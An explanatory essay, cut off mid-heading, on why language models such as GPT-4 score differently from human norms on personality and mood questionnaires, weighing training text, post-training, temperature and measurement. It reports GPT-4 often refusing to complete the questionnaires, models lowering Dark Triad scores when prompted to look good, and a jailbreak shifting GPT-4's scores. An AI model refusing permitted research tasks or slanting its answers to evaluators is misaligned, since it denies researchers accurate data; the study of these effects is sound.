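# Can training on human text explain why language models' personality scores differ from human norms?

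## The GPT-4 study that raised the question

A large language model is a program that generates text after training on an enormous amount of writing, most of it by people. For several years, researchers have given these models the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure personality and mood, so the models' scores can be compared with those of human respondents. Many of the scores are close to the human average, but some are far from it, which is odd because the models learned mostly from human writing.

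In *On the Psychology of GPT-4* (2024), Barua, Brase and colleagues, a team of four computer scientists and a psychologist at Kansas State University, gave GPT-4 nine psychological tests. GPT-4 was then one of the most capable models from the American company OpenAI. It scored far higher than the average person on honesty and humility and much lower on manipulativeness, and it showed very little depression and a moderate amount of anxiety. The team asked how a system built from human text could score this way, and said they could not tell. By late 2026 GPT-4 is several generations old and its scores are of historical interest, but the question applies just as well to its successors.

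### Questionnaires, scores and human norms

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements that the respondent rates on a scale. The longest one in the study, the HEXACO-100, has a hundred statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One is about planning ahead to avoid a last-minute scramble. The psychologists Kibeom Lee and Michael Ashton designed the questionnaire to measure six broad traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. Honesty-humility covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed, and the older Big Five model of personality has no trait that matches it.

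*Psychometric Properties of the HEXACO-100* (Lee and Ashton, 2016) describes how each trait is scored from sixteen statements. For between seven and ten of them, agreement indicates less of the trait, so the scorer reverses those answers (a 5 becomes a 1, a 4 becomes a 2) before averaging all sixteen. This guards against a tendency to agree with everything. On a scale with eight reversed statements, someone who strongly agreed with all sixteen would score exactly 3, the midpoint.

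A score of 4.3 means little without a human norm, which is the mean and spread of a stated sample of people's scores on the same questionnaire. Lee and Ashton report two samples for the HEXACO-100, one of 100,318 people who took it online in 2014 and 2015 and one of 2,868 university students. Most trait means were close to 3, but openness reached about 3.7 in the online sample. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, was around 0.60. A respondent who scores 0.6 points above the mean is therefore one standard deviation above it, and if the scores follow a bell curve, about five people in six score lower.

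The "average human" in such comparisons is always the average of a particular group, and the choice of group affects the comparison. *Your HEXACO-PI-R Results* (Lee and Ashton, 2018) compares individual test-takers with Canadian university students, whose median honesty-humility score was 3.22, with the middle 80 per cent between 2.41 and 3.97. In June 2014 a popular science magazine linked to the online HEXACO in an article on Machiavellianism, and tabloids soon followed with headlines asking readers how Machiavellian they were. Lee and Ashton found that people who arrived after the tabloid articles averaged 0.23 standard deviations lower on honesty-humility than earlier visitors. Women scored higher than men on the trait by 0.42 standard deviations online and 0.49 among students.

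*The impact of anxiety and depression levels on the Big Five personality* describes the Beck Depression Inventory and the Beck Anxiety Inventory as having 21 items each. The respondent rates every item from 0 to 3, and the ratings are added to give a total between 0 and 63. Clinicians usually compare that total with severity bands rather than a population mean, which matters when asking whether a model is more anxious than people are.

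### How OpenAI made GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the outline in two steps. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a document, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that really came next, then nudges the model's internal numbers so that this token would have been a little more probable. Over a passage of $n$ tokens, $w_1$ to $w_n$, training works to lower the average

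$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln\frac{1}{P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})}$$

where $P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$ is the probability that the model gave to the actual token $w_t$ after seeing everything before it. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) still calls next-token prediction the fundamental training objective of modern language models.

The formula has no term for honesty or anxiety. The right prediction is whatever continues the passage, whether that is a boast or a diary of a bad week. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and any trait it shows on a questionnaire must come from the training text or from how the network generalises from it.

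Post-training is the training that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually includes instruction tuning, which uses example requests with good answers, and preference training, which moves the model towards answers that people, or models standing in for them, rate higher. Both methods introduce somebody's idea of a good answer. OpenAI used a form of preference training called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and credits post-training with better factuality and closer "adherence to desired behavior". Citing competition and safety, OpenAI declined to describe in the report how it had assembled the training data or to give further details of the training method.

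OpenAI trained GPT-4 on publicly available data, such as internet text, and on data licensed from others. The phrase "trained on human writing" fits newer models less well. Anthropic's 2026 *Claude Fable 5* system card lists synthetic data as training data, alongside information from the internet and other datasets.

The experiment also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters when the program picks each token from the trained model's probabilities. At zero, the program always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks less probable ones more often. A questionnaire score at temperature 1.0 is therefore closer to a sample of the answers the model might give, while a score at 0.0 is closer to its single most probable answer.

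### The experiment and the scores

Barua and colleagues ran every test at temperatures of 0.0, 0.5 and 1.0. Besides the HEXACO-100 and the two Beck inventories, they used the Dirty Dozen, a twelve-statement measure of the Dark Triad of Machiavellianism (manipulativeness), narcissism and psychopathy. The other five tests covered sexism, sex roles, numeracy and two kinds of cognitive reflection, the ability to resist an intuitive wrong answer. They deliberately kept the prompt plain, putting the instructions and questions in one text file, much as a person would see them on paper.

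The researchers wanted five complete sets of answers per test at each temperature, and stopped after 50 attempts. GPT-4 often refused on the grounds that an AI has no feelings or emotions and so could not supply the data. As a result, 50 attempts at the HEXACO produced only one valid run at temperature 0.0 and two at 1.0, though the target of five was met at 0.5. The description "honest, and humble" in the paper's title is therefore based on eight completed questionnaires, and the highest average honesty-humility score, at temperature 0.0, comes from a single questionnaire.

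The table gives the averages over valid runs, with the human figures that the paper cites.

| Scale | Temp. 0.0 | Temp. 0.5 | Temp. 1.0 | Human figure cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HEXACO (1–5)** | | | | |
| Honesty-humility | 4.69 | 4.30 | 4.50 | about 3–3.5 |
| Emotionality | 3.31 | 3.55 | 3.47 | about 3–3.5 |
| Extraversion | 3.88 | 3.71 | 4.13 | about 3–3.5 |
| Agreeableness | 3.88 | 3.55 | 4.10 | about 3–3.5 |
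| Conscientiousness | 3.81 | 4.13 | 4.50 | about 3–3.5 |
| Openness | 3.88 | 3.90 | 3.91 | about 3–3.5 |
| **Dark Triad (1–9)** | | | | |
| Machiavellianism | 1.65 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.78 |
| Psychopathy | 2.10 | 2.20 | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| Narcissism | 2.83 | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.88 |
| **Beck inventories (0–63)** | | | | |
| Anxiety | 30.25 | 30.25 | 22.38 | 0–21 low, 22–35 moderate |
| Depression | 2.40 | 4.40 | 11.80 | 1–10 normal, 11–16 mild |

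Honesty-humility showed the largest gap on the HEXACO and the only one that appeared at every temperature. GPT-4's averages were roughly 1.8 to 2.5 standard deviations above the Canadian students' median of 3.22 (standard deviation 0.60), which puts them above the students' 90th percentile. Barua and colleagues describe extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness as slightly high but generally normal. That slightly understates the results, because agreeableness at temperatures 0.0 and 1.0 and conscientiousness at 1.0 were also above the students' 90th percentile.

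On the Dark Triad, Machiavellianism came out at about half the human mean and narcissism was also lower, while psychopathy hardly differed. (The norms in the table are the ones the paper gives when it introduces the test; a later table in the same paper swaps two of them.)

The Beck scores are harder to compare with human norms, because the paper cites only severity bands for them, and these don't show how far a score is from the average person's. For anxiety, *Associations between (sub) clinical stress- and anxiety symptoms in mentally healthy individuals* cites a mean of 11.02 for a non-clinical group, with a standard deviation of 10.46. That would put GPT-4's 30.25 about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. The same article uses stricter bands, which count any score of 26 or more as severe, so whether GPT-4 is "moderately anxious" depends partly on the choice of cut-off. Depression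 scores were almost always low. The 11.80 at temperature 1.0 is due almost entirely to one run that scored 53, in the range for extreme depression; every other run scored 11 or lower.

The paper's standard deviation of 0.11 for honesty-humility at temperature 0.5 is the spread over five runs of one model, so it isn't comparable with the standard deviation of 0.60 between people. The fair human comparison is with one person taking the test twice. Henry, Thielmann and colleagues (2022), in *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, had 416 people do that 13 days apart and found a median correlation of .88 for the six traits. Barua and colleagues had too few runs for a statistical analysis, but their impression was that GPT-4 was less stable than people are, though its scores seldom varied much. Its answers varied even at temperature 0.0, where the depression totals had a standard deviation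 of 3.36.

Other researchers had already seen GPT-4 depart from human norms. *Who is ChatGPT?* (2023), by Jen-tse Huang and colleagues, reported that GPT-4 scored 4.7 for conscientiousness on a Big Five questionnaire, against a human mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.7. The score dropped to 3.9 when the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get round the model's trained restrictions.

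The newest large survey suggests that part of the mood pattern has lasted. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 11 inventories in Russian, including both Beck inventories, to 22 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna. Most of the models still showed more anxiety than depression. The exceptions included GigaChat, from the Russian company Sber, which had the highest depression scores, and GPT-6-Luna, which showed no symptoms at all. The personality scores held steady across runs and temperatures, but the anxiety and depression scores were the least stable measured. A single Beck average from 2024 therefore deserves less weight than a single HEXACO average, even before considering the number of runs behind each.

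### Why the scores puzzled the researchers

Barua and colleagues write that their tests assess the personality a human user perceives in GPT-4. They do not think GPT-4 is sentient, and they doubt that it is yet clear what it means to ask whether a model has a personality. Their puzzle remains, because a perceived personality also has to come from somewhere.

The researchers argue that a model pretrained to predict the next word of publicly available texts should pick up whatever those texts convey, and they doubt that the texts convey unusual honesty or humility. They consider average scores "a much more natural outcome". Several of their results fit this expectation, and they treat those as unsurprising. For example, GPT-4's sex-role score fell in the androgynous middle range with a slight masculine lean, which they attribute to a likely surplus of male perspectives in the training data.

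The researchers can also fit the depression scores into this explanation, with an adjustment. Perhaps a large body of public text conveys little depression, so a low score should be expected. The single run that scored 53 may then reflect the occasional training text that did convey it. They think this reasoning fails for anxiety, because they see no reason why public text should convey more anxiety than people have. If anything, they would have expected less. They conjecture that the anxiety scores are a side effect of OpenAI's engineering, since a system that developers have pushed to be very cautious might come out anxious on a questionnaire.

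They then consider the direction of the deviations. Higher honesty-humility, lower Machiavellianism and lower narcissism all make the system "nicer", more pleasant to deal with and less threatening than the average human. They add that higher anxiety "arguably" does too. A company selling a product would have reason to want such a profile, but there is no particular reason to expect accidents of the training text to shift all these traits in that direction.

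This is suggestive, but weaker than it first looks. The researchers accept that published text may express less depression than people feel, but find it inconceivable that it might express more anxiety, and they didn't measure the text for either. Their sexism results also fit the pattern poorly. On a scale from 0 to 5 where people average between 2.0 and 2.5, GPT-4 scored 2.22 at temperature 0.0 and 3.12 at 1.0, so it came out somewhat more sexist than people at the highest temperature. The researchers found the rise itself strange, because if temperature only added noise around a true score, the scores should spread out without their mean changing. They suggest that a higher temperature may let through responses that the developers had discouraged, but say they have no evidence for this.

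Barua and colleagues say a "double black box" kept them from going further. The first box is the network. Engineers can write down its mathematics exactly, but when the paper appeared nobody could explain how a capacity such as conversing in an apparently honest and humble way emerges from it. The second box is the company, because OpenAI had not disclosed what it did to the model between pretraining and release. An outsider who sees a high honesty-humility score therefore cannot tell whether it came from pretraining or from later changes. Barua and colleagues conclude that the cause "is not publicly assessable".

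### Four accounts of the deviations

Work since then has produced four main explanations for such deviations. On the text account, the content of human writing is enough to explain a model's scores, including the deviations. Fedorinina and colleagues start from something like this view when they write that models inevitably absorb traits of the people who wrote the training data. On the post-training account, the deviations come from what developers do after pretraining. By 2026 that can include character training, which the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes as post-training designed to craft a model's traits, values and manner. On the character account, set out by Marks, Lindsey and Olah in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), a model learns many characters from text, and post-training and the prompt select the one that answers. On the measurement account, many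 deviations reflect how models respond to questionnaires and not a trait that needs explaining. Popa, Cola and colleagues strengthened this suspicion in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) by showing that most of seven models gave lower Dark Triad scores when the prompt supplied a reason to look good.

Some of these explanations can be true together, but the text and post-training accounts imply different scores for a base model, which can be tested. If the text is responsible, GPT-4 should have scored unusually high on honesty and humility before OpenAI's post-training began, whereas if post-training is responsible, the base model should have scored near the human norm. Barua and colleagues raised the second possibility when they wrote that a "pure" language model might not score as high. OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after post-training on academic and professional exams, and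 found that the two versions did equally well on the multiple-choice questions. For personality, Barua and colleagues had only the post-trained model's answers.

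## The argument that human text should produce human averages

Barua and colleagues expected a model trained on human writing to score like an average human. In full, their reasoning is roughly as follows.

1. Pretraining makes a model's probabilities match the text it learned from.
2. People wrote that text.
3. People's traits show in what they write.
4. So the model's answers to a questionnaire should centre on the human average.

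The first three statements are more or less true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them, even for a base model that has learned its text perfectly. If the argument were right, a very high honesty-humility score would be an anomaly that OpenAI must somehow have caused.

### What next-token training rewards

The pretraining loss is the average of $\ln(1/P)$ over the tokens that really came next. Take one point in the text, where somebody has copied out a questionnaire statement and is about to write a digit from 1 to 5. Suppose that in documents like this one the digit $k$ follows with frequency $p_k$, and that the model gives it probability $q_k$. The average loss at that point is

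$$L(q)=\sum_{k=1}^{5}p_k\ln\frac{1}{q_k}=H(p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) gives the same identity for whole passages. The first term, the entropy $H(p)$, depends only on how varied the text is, so training cannot change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the text's. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives each answer the probability with which it occurs in the text.

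Suppose the answers 1 to 5 have probabilities 0.10, 0.20, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.15, which makes the mean answer 3.25. A model that matches these probabilities has an average loss of 1.53. A model that puts 90 per cent on 3, the digit nearest the mean, and divides the rest equally has a loss of 2.97. This is far worse than the 1.61 for a model that gives all five answers the same probability. Next-token training heavily penalises a model for putting most of its probability on an average answer, because most of the writers gave a different one.

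In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe pretraining as density estimation, which means inferring a probability distribution from samples. The best possible base model would match the distribution of its training text, though they note that this would take a prohibitive amount of data.

Real base models seem to get fairly close when the answer is short. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters by drawing many answers to each question at temperature 1. When base models answered in a word or a sentence, their confidence matched their accuracy well. On questions where about 70 per cent of a model's answers agreed, the shared answer was right about 70 per cent of the time. They propose that a model with 70 per cent confidence and 60 per cent accuracy could lower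 its loss just by reducing its confidence, and that training should already have made such a simple improvement.

Unlike personality statements, those questions had correct answers, so the result applies here only by analogy. The length of the response may also matter. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) points out that errors accumulate when a model generates text, because it takes its own output as input. This is a small concern for one digit but a larger one for the hundred in a row that the HEXACO-100 requires.

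### The mean and the most probable answer

So a good base model holds a distribution of answers. What a researcher gets out of it depends on the temperature, which reshapes the distribution before the program draws from it:

$$q_k(T)=\frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T=1$ the probabilities are unchanged, and lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between them. The results for the distribution above are as follows.

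| Temperature | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 3.46 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 3.25 |

At temperature zero the model answers 4 every time, although almost two-thirds of the writers gave a different answer. If all sixteen statements for a trait had this distribution (after reverse-scoring the reversed ones), the model would score 4.00, while the writers average 3.25. With a standard deviation of 0.60 between people, the model would be 1.25 standard deviations above the writers' average, even without post-training. The full gap appears only if the answers lean towards the trait on every statement, rather than just towards agreement.

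An older experiment shows the same effect in a real model. Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022), in *Who is GPT-3?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3 for its age and gender at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1. At temperature 0, its answers described a 33-year-old woman. Across a hundred answers at temperature 1, the age ranged from 13 to 75 with an average of 25.6, and the gender was female 60 per cent of the time. The age given at temperature 0 was thus about seven years above the average at temperature 1, and the temperature 0 results included no male answers.

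Temperature had a much smaller effect on personality scores. Miotto and colleagues used the HEXACO-60, a shorter version with ten statements per trait. GPT-3 scored 3.80 on honesty-humility at temperature 0, 3.74 at 0.5 and 3.72 at 1, and no trait changed by more than 0.18 points between temperatures 0 and 1. These honesty-humility scores are all within the range of the human comparison groups' means, which ran from 3.04 for male students to 3.98 for women in a community sample. This is about the best evidence for the simple argument, although Miotto and colleagues don't specify whether they used a base model or an instruction-tuned one.

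GPT-4 gives a harder test. If its probabilities contained ordinary human answers, and its honesty-humility score was high only because the program kept picking the most likely one, the score should have fallen towards the human norm as the temperature rose, and reached it at 1.0. At that temperature, Barua and colleagues were sampling from GPT-4's unaltered probabilities, because they left OpenAI's other sampling setting, top-p, at 1, which keeps every token available.

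*Personality testing of Large Language Models* (2023) uses a human norm of 3.30 with a standard deviation of 0.74, both slightly higher than the Canadian students' figures. GPT-4 scored 4.69, 4.30 and 4.50 at temperatures 0, 0.5 and 1, which is 1.39, 1.00 and 1.20 points above the norm. It completed too few questionnaires for the dip at 0.5 to be worth interpreting, but the size of the gap at temperature 1 matters because the predicted gap there is zero. GPT-4 was still 1.6 standard deviations above the norm at that setting, and the reported spread implies that both completed questionnaires scored above 4.

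This shows only that GPT-4's high score was not just a result of taking the likeliest answer from an otherwise average distribution. But the answers were sampled from a post-trained model, and temperature 1 does not undo post-training. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements, in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and noticeably less so afterwards. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same loss of calibration in instruction-tuned models generally. We can't tell from the released model's scores whether the average in GPT-4's pretraining text was, say, 3.3 or 4.5.

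### From writers to answers

Even a perfect base model sampled at temperature 1 would give a mean answer equal to the mean of its training text. That mean would match the average person's answer only if every person counted equally in the text.

They don't, because a training corpus counts words and some people write far more of them than others. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, make the point with a formula for survey answers. In a simplified form,

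$$P(\text{answer})=\sum_b P(\text{answer}\mid b)\,P(b)$$

where $b$ is a type of writer and $P(b)$ is that type's share of the text the model learned from, which may be nothing like its share of the population. On their view a model such as GPT-3 holds many distributions of answers, and the prompt determines which of them it draws on. Their remedy, which they call silicon sampling, is to give the model short first-person backstories taken from the respondents of a real, representative survey. That replaces the text's mix of writers with the population's. Barua's team used a plain prompt with no backstory, which leaves the mix as pretraining and post-training made it.

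Some people write far more than others, which could move a model's scores away from the human average, but this alone is unlikely to explain GPT-4's score on honesty-humility. Pew Research Center (2019) found that the most active 10 per cent of American Twitter users wrote 80 per cent of the tweets. Suppose a model learned only from text with that imbalance, and its answers directly reflected the writers' traits. If the most active tenth scored half a point higher on honesty-humility than everyone else, the model would score 0.35 points above the population average, a modest deviation. To raise a population average of 3.30 to GPT-4's 4.50, the most active tenth would have to average 4.84 out of 5 and everyone else 3.13, which seems very unlikely.

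Texts may also differ in how much they reveal about a writer's character. Argyle and colleagues had people and GPT-3 list four words describing each American political party, then asked 2,873 readers to judge the lists. The readers could infer something of the writer's politics, and they took GPT-3's lists for human work about as often as the human ones (61.2 against 61.7 per cent). So four words can reveal something about a writer, at least when the topic is politics and the writer is asked for an opinion. Court judgments and computer code, which also go into training corpora, probably reveal much less about whether their authors are modest.

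A more basic difficulty is that a base model given a questionnaire continues the document. It isn't instructed to estimate how honest the people who wrote its training text were. Documents in which a numbered personality statement precedes a digit are also unusual, and may be worked examples in textbooks or posted quiz results. Miotto and colleagues warn that GPT-3's training data may have included the HEXACO itself, along with papers describing the expected profile. A model could therefore learn a great deal about human honesty from novels and arguments and still answer the questionnaire based on other questionnaires in its training data.

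*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) showed how large this difficulty was in models of the time. It tested 43 models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 and GPT-4, on 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Most people answer no when asked whether they have given birth in the past year, while answers to the question about sex split almost evenly. The base models' answers were about equally varied on both questions.

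Much of the models' behaviour depended on the option labels, since they favoured whichever option had the letter A. Once the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, the base models gave every answer nearly the same probability, and on average the models were no closer to the census than a uniform guess. Any large collection of text contains ample evidence that most people did not have a baby last year, but the models' answers to the form did not reflect it.

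Uniform guessing can produce near-human averages on a personality questionnaire, which complicates the argument. If all five answers are equally likely, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation of the answers is 1.41. Most human averages on the HEXACO are also close to 3. Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, gave a Big Five questionnaire to the base version of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. Its five trait scores lay between 3.07 and 3.33, with standard deviations of 1.32 to 1.44, close to what uniform guessing would produce. A base model with near-human averages may therefore have learned what people are like, or it may be answering without taking in the questions.

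### A stronger version of the text account

A stronger version of the argument drops the assumption that the text represents the average person. It holds that a model's scores reflect what its training text contains, whoever wrote it and in whatever proportions. The points above about prolific writers don't count against this version, because it already allows for them. If published writing is mostly polite and careful about how its authors look, a model that learns it well will score as honest and humble. *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?* (2024) quotes an earlier hypothesis that language models' answers carry the personality traits of their training data.

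The strong version of the argument becomes very easy to defend once researchers infer what the text contains from the model's answers, because it can no longer be tested. Barua's team explained both GPT-4's low depression scores and its one extreme score by what public text might convey. The only evidence for either explanation was the score it was meant to explain, so a high average could have been explained just as easily as a low one.

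Testing this argument requires measuring the text first, or changing the text and seeing whether the scores follow. Wang and colleagues did some of both. They continued the pretraining of Llama-3-8B on eleven different mixtures of text, including legal opinions, classic literature and technical forums, drawing the same number of tokens from each source. Extraversion fell in all eleven versions, by up to 0.42 points. Neuroticism fell in ten, most of all after classic literature (from 3.14 to 2.75). So text alone can change the scores, but the changes are small. If the thousand statements in the questionnaire divide evenly among five traits, chance alone could produce differences of about a quarter of a point, and most of the 55 changes across traits and versions were smaller than that.

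The researchers are less convincing on why particular texts had particular effects. They link commands in the text ("Fix the syntax error") to extraversion. But the mathematical mixture had about twice the share of commands of any other, and the model trained on it scored 2.99 on extraversion, well below the original model's 3.33. They attribute this to mathematicians' frequent use of "we". That may be right, but with five linguistic measures and eleven mixtures, at least one measure will nearly always fit the result. A better test would be to predict the scores for a twelfth mixture before training on it.

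*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses a cleaner design, comparing base models that differ in their pretraining data. Each model took TRAIT, a test of about eight thousand multiple-choice questions on the Big Five and the Dark Triad, with the questions repeated in six formats. The study's one drawback here is that the researchers counted only the most probable letter as the model's answer. If a change in the pretraining data raised the probability of an honest answer from 20 to 35 per cent while another answer stayed at 40, the score would stay the same. Recording the probability of every answer would reveal the change.

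The simple version of the text account predicts that a base model sampled at temperature 1 will score near 3.3 on honesty-humility. To explain GPT-4's score, the strong version has to predict that the base model already scores well above 3.3 and that post-training adds little.

The spread of scores between runs is also informative, and a model is less likely to match the human spread by chance than the human average. People who give one honest answer tend to give others, which is why their total scores differ so much. If a base model continues a whole questionnaire as a single writer would, its scores over many runs should vary about as much as people's do, with a standard deviation of 0.6 or 0.7. Sixteen independent random answers would give only 0.35. GPT-3's scores in 2022 had a standard deviation of 0.24 at temperature 1, compared with 0.50 to 0.71 in the human samples, but Miotto and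 colleagues had put each HEXACO statement in a separate prompt, so the answers could not influence one another.

Comparisons of base and post-trained models give some evidence against the claim that post-training adds little. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models score about one standard deviation lower on neuroticism and about one and a half higher on openness than pretrained-only models.

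## How written text differs from the people who write it

The stronger version of the text account depends on what human writing contains, which researchers can measure without giving a model a questionnaire. But most studies of text collections measure emotion, authorship or politics, and inferring personality scores from these takes some guesswork.

### The emotional tone of text

The words people use most tend to be positive. For *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (2014), Dodds, Clark and colleagues took the 5,000 to 10,000 most common words from each of 24 collections of text in ten languages, including news, books, song lyrics and social media. They paid native speakers to rate the words from 1 (saddest) to 9 (happiest), with 50 ratings per word. The median word scored above the neutral 5 in every collection. *Positivity of the English language* (2011), an earlier study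 of English alone, found the same bias and interpreted it as a sign that people's writing tends towards "prosocial communication".

At face value, this should lower a model's neuroticism and depression scores. It might also raise its extraversion score, because extraverted people may use more social and positive words, as *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) notes. It fits Barua and colleagues' guess that public text conveys little depression.

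But the neutral point in this research is the middle of a rating scale for words, and the writers' own moods may also be above neutral. Showing that text is happier than the people who wrote it would require measuring both. Ratings of single words also ignore context ("not happy" contains a happy word), and Dodds and colleagues warn that their result doesn't mean every text is positive. By their measure, *Moby Dick* and *Crime and Punishment* both score low at the end. A cheerful vocabulary is also little evidence of honesty-humility, which includes sincerity and a lack of greed.

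Online posts are more mixed, and their tone depends on which posts a collection includes. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025), Xing, Hong and colleagues compared short, popular tweets with long tweets that nobody had liked, shared or answered. The popular tweets' average score for negative sentiment was three times as high (0.175 against 0.058), and their score for anger was about five times as high. Training on a corpus rich in popular short posts should therefore raise a model's neuroticism score and lower its agreeableness score. However, when the researchers sorted tweets by quality instead, the superficial ones were slightly less negative than the thoughtful ones, because the thoughtful group included a lot of long political commentary.

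The emotional tone of a pretraining corpus can also depend on whether one counts words or sentences. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares BabyLM, a small research corpus, with the corpus used to train BERT, an older Google model. BabyLM had more emotion words, especially for joy and surprise, but its sentences were more negative overall.

Models can also write more positively than people do. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a standard sentiment tool to score sentences from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). The human sentences averaged 0.135, compared with 0.146 for Google's Gemma, 0.160 for Meta's Llama and 0.260 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The human sample was not the models' training data, so the comparison doesn't directly test whether training text explains the difference. But if the general positivity of text were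 responsible for GPT-4o's score, Gemma and Llama would probably have scored further above the human average too.

### Who writes the web, and what developers keep

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of over 300 billion web pages. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), the archive's most frequent sites include Wikipedia, eBay, and the blog host blogspot.com. If people who blog are more anxious or more open than average, training on their pages should raise a model's neuroticism or openness scores. The archive leaves out pages that require a login, including a lot of social media.

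Developers then filter the archive, usually removing hate-speech forums and adult pages. This should raise agreeableness scores and lower psychopathy scores. It also makes two of the four accounts harder to tell apart, because a company's ideas about acceptable text can shape a base model before post-training begins.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million English-language websites from Common Crawl to work out who ran them. Three-quarters of the sites belonged to organisations. Among the individuals who ran sites, the most common jobs were in the arts, design, entertainment, sport and media.

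Organisations seldom publish text about feeling low, so their pages should lower neuroticism and depression scores. They could raise or lower honesty-humility, because a company website may stress fair dealing but is unlikely to be modest. The many artists and writers among the individuals might raise openness. These are inferences from occupation, since Lucy and colleagues had no personality scores. They also counted sites rather than words, so a shop's one-page site counts as much as a large archive.

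They also tested ten filters that developers use to remove low-quality or non-English pages. One set of rules, from Google DeepMind's Gopher model, checks only formal properties such as length, repetition and the share of symbols. It removed 16 per cent of counsellors' pages and 42 per cent of jewellery designers', probably because the designers' pages consisted largely of pictures and product names. This unintentionally gives people who write patiently about other people's feelings a larger share of the corpus than they had on the open web, which should raise models' agreeableness scores a little.

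### Whose views models reproduce

Politics offers the closest thing to a full test of the text account, because researchers have measured both the training text and the models trained on it. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled between 174,000 and 474,000 documents from each of the four pretraining corpora behind three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Around 95 per cent of the documents had no clear political leaning. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one.

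The team then asked the models about 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites, using 72 wordings of each statement and repeating each wording 30 times. Across eight policy issues, the models' stances correlated with those in their training text at 0.88 on average. The correlation was 0.92 for the base version of Olmo 3, so the lean in the text appeared in the model before it was trained as an assistant. Two of Olmo 3's post-training datasets leaned further left, with left-to-right ratios of 6.28 and 4.46 to one, but the correlation hardly rose.

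This is probably the best evidence that a base model's answers follow the content of its corpus, but a correlation of 0.92 overstates its strength. Each correlation uses only eight data points. The four corpora also agree with one another almost perfectly (0.96 on average), so Olmo 3 would match Falcon's corpus about as well as its own. The base models' answers were weak and inconsistent, and Pythia's correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant. Ceron and colleagues call the link associative, not causal.

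If the left lean in political text affects a model's questionnaire answers, it should lower sexism scores, since gender equality was among the typical topics of the left-leaning documents. But GPT-4's sexism score was average at temperature 0 and above average at 1.0. OpenAI's undisclosed training data may have been different, or a lean in political text may not affect answers on a psychological scale.

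Older work found that the lean appeared mainly after post-training. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models with American survey respondents on 1,498 questions. It scored how closely each model's spread of answers matched each group's, with 1 being a perfect match. OpenAI's base model davinci matched every political group about equally, from 0.768 for the very liberal to 0.792 for moderates. The later text-davinci-003, tuned with human feedback, scored 0.721 for liberals and 0.661 for the very conservative. It matched every group less closely than davinci did, and its scores differed more between groups.

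That doesn't show that davinci's training text was politically neutral, because a base model that spreads its answers almost evenly over the options will match every group moderately well. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models of that period answered census questions this way.

The nationality of the writers matters too. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT the World Values Survey, sampled 1,000 answers per question, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The model's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay and furthest from those from countries such as Ethiopia and Pakistan. The greater a country's cultural distance from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the model's (a correlation of −0.70). Atari and colleagues think the training data are the most likely cause,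 though they could not separate the effect of the data from that of OpenAI's efforts to make the model's output harmless.

People in Western, educated and rich societies tend to trust strangers more and conform less. Training on text from those societies might therefore raise a model's agreeableness score relative to a worldwide norm. This effect explains little of GPT-4's honesty-humility score, because the human norm for that trait came from Canadian university students. A model that had absorbed a Western personality should score about the same as those students, but GPT-4 scored about two standard deviations higher.

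### Training a model on tweets

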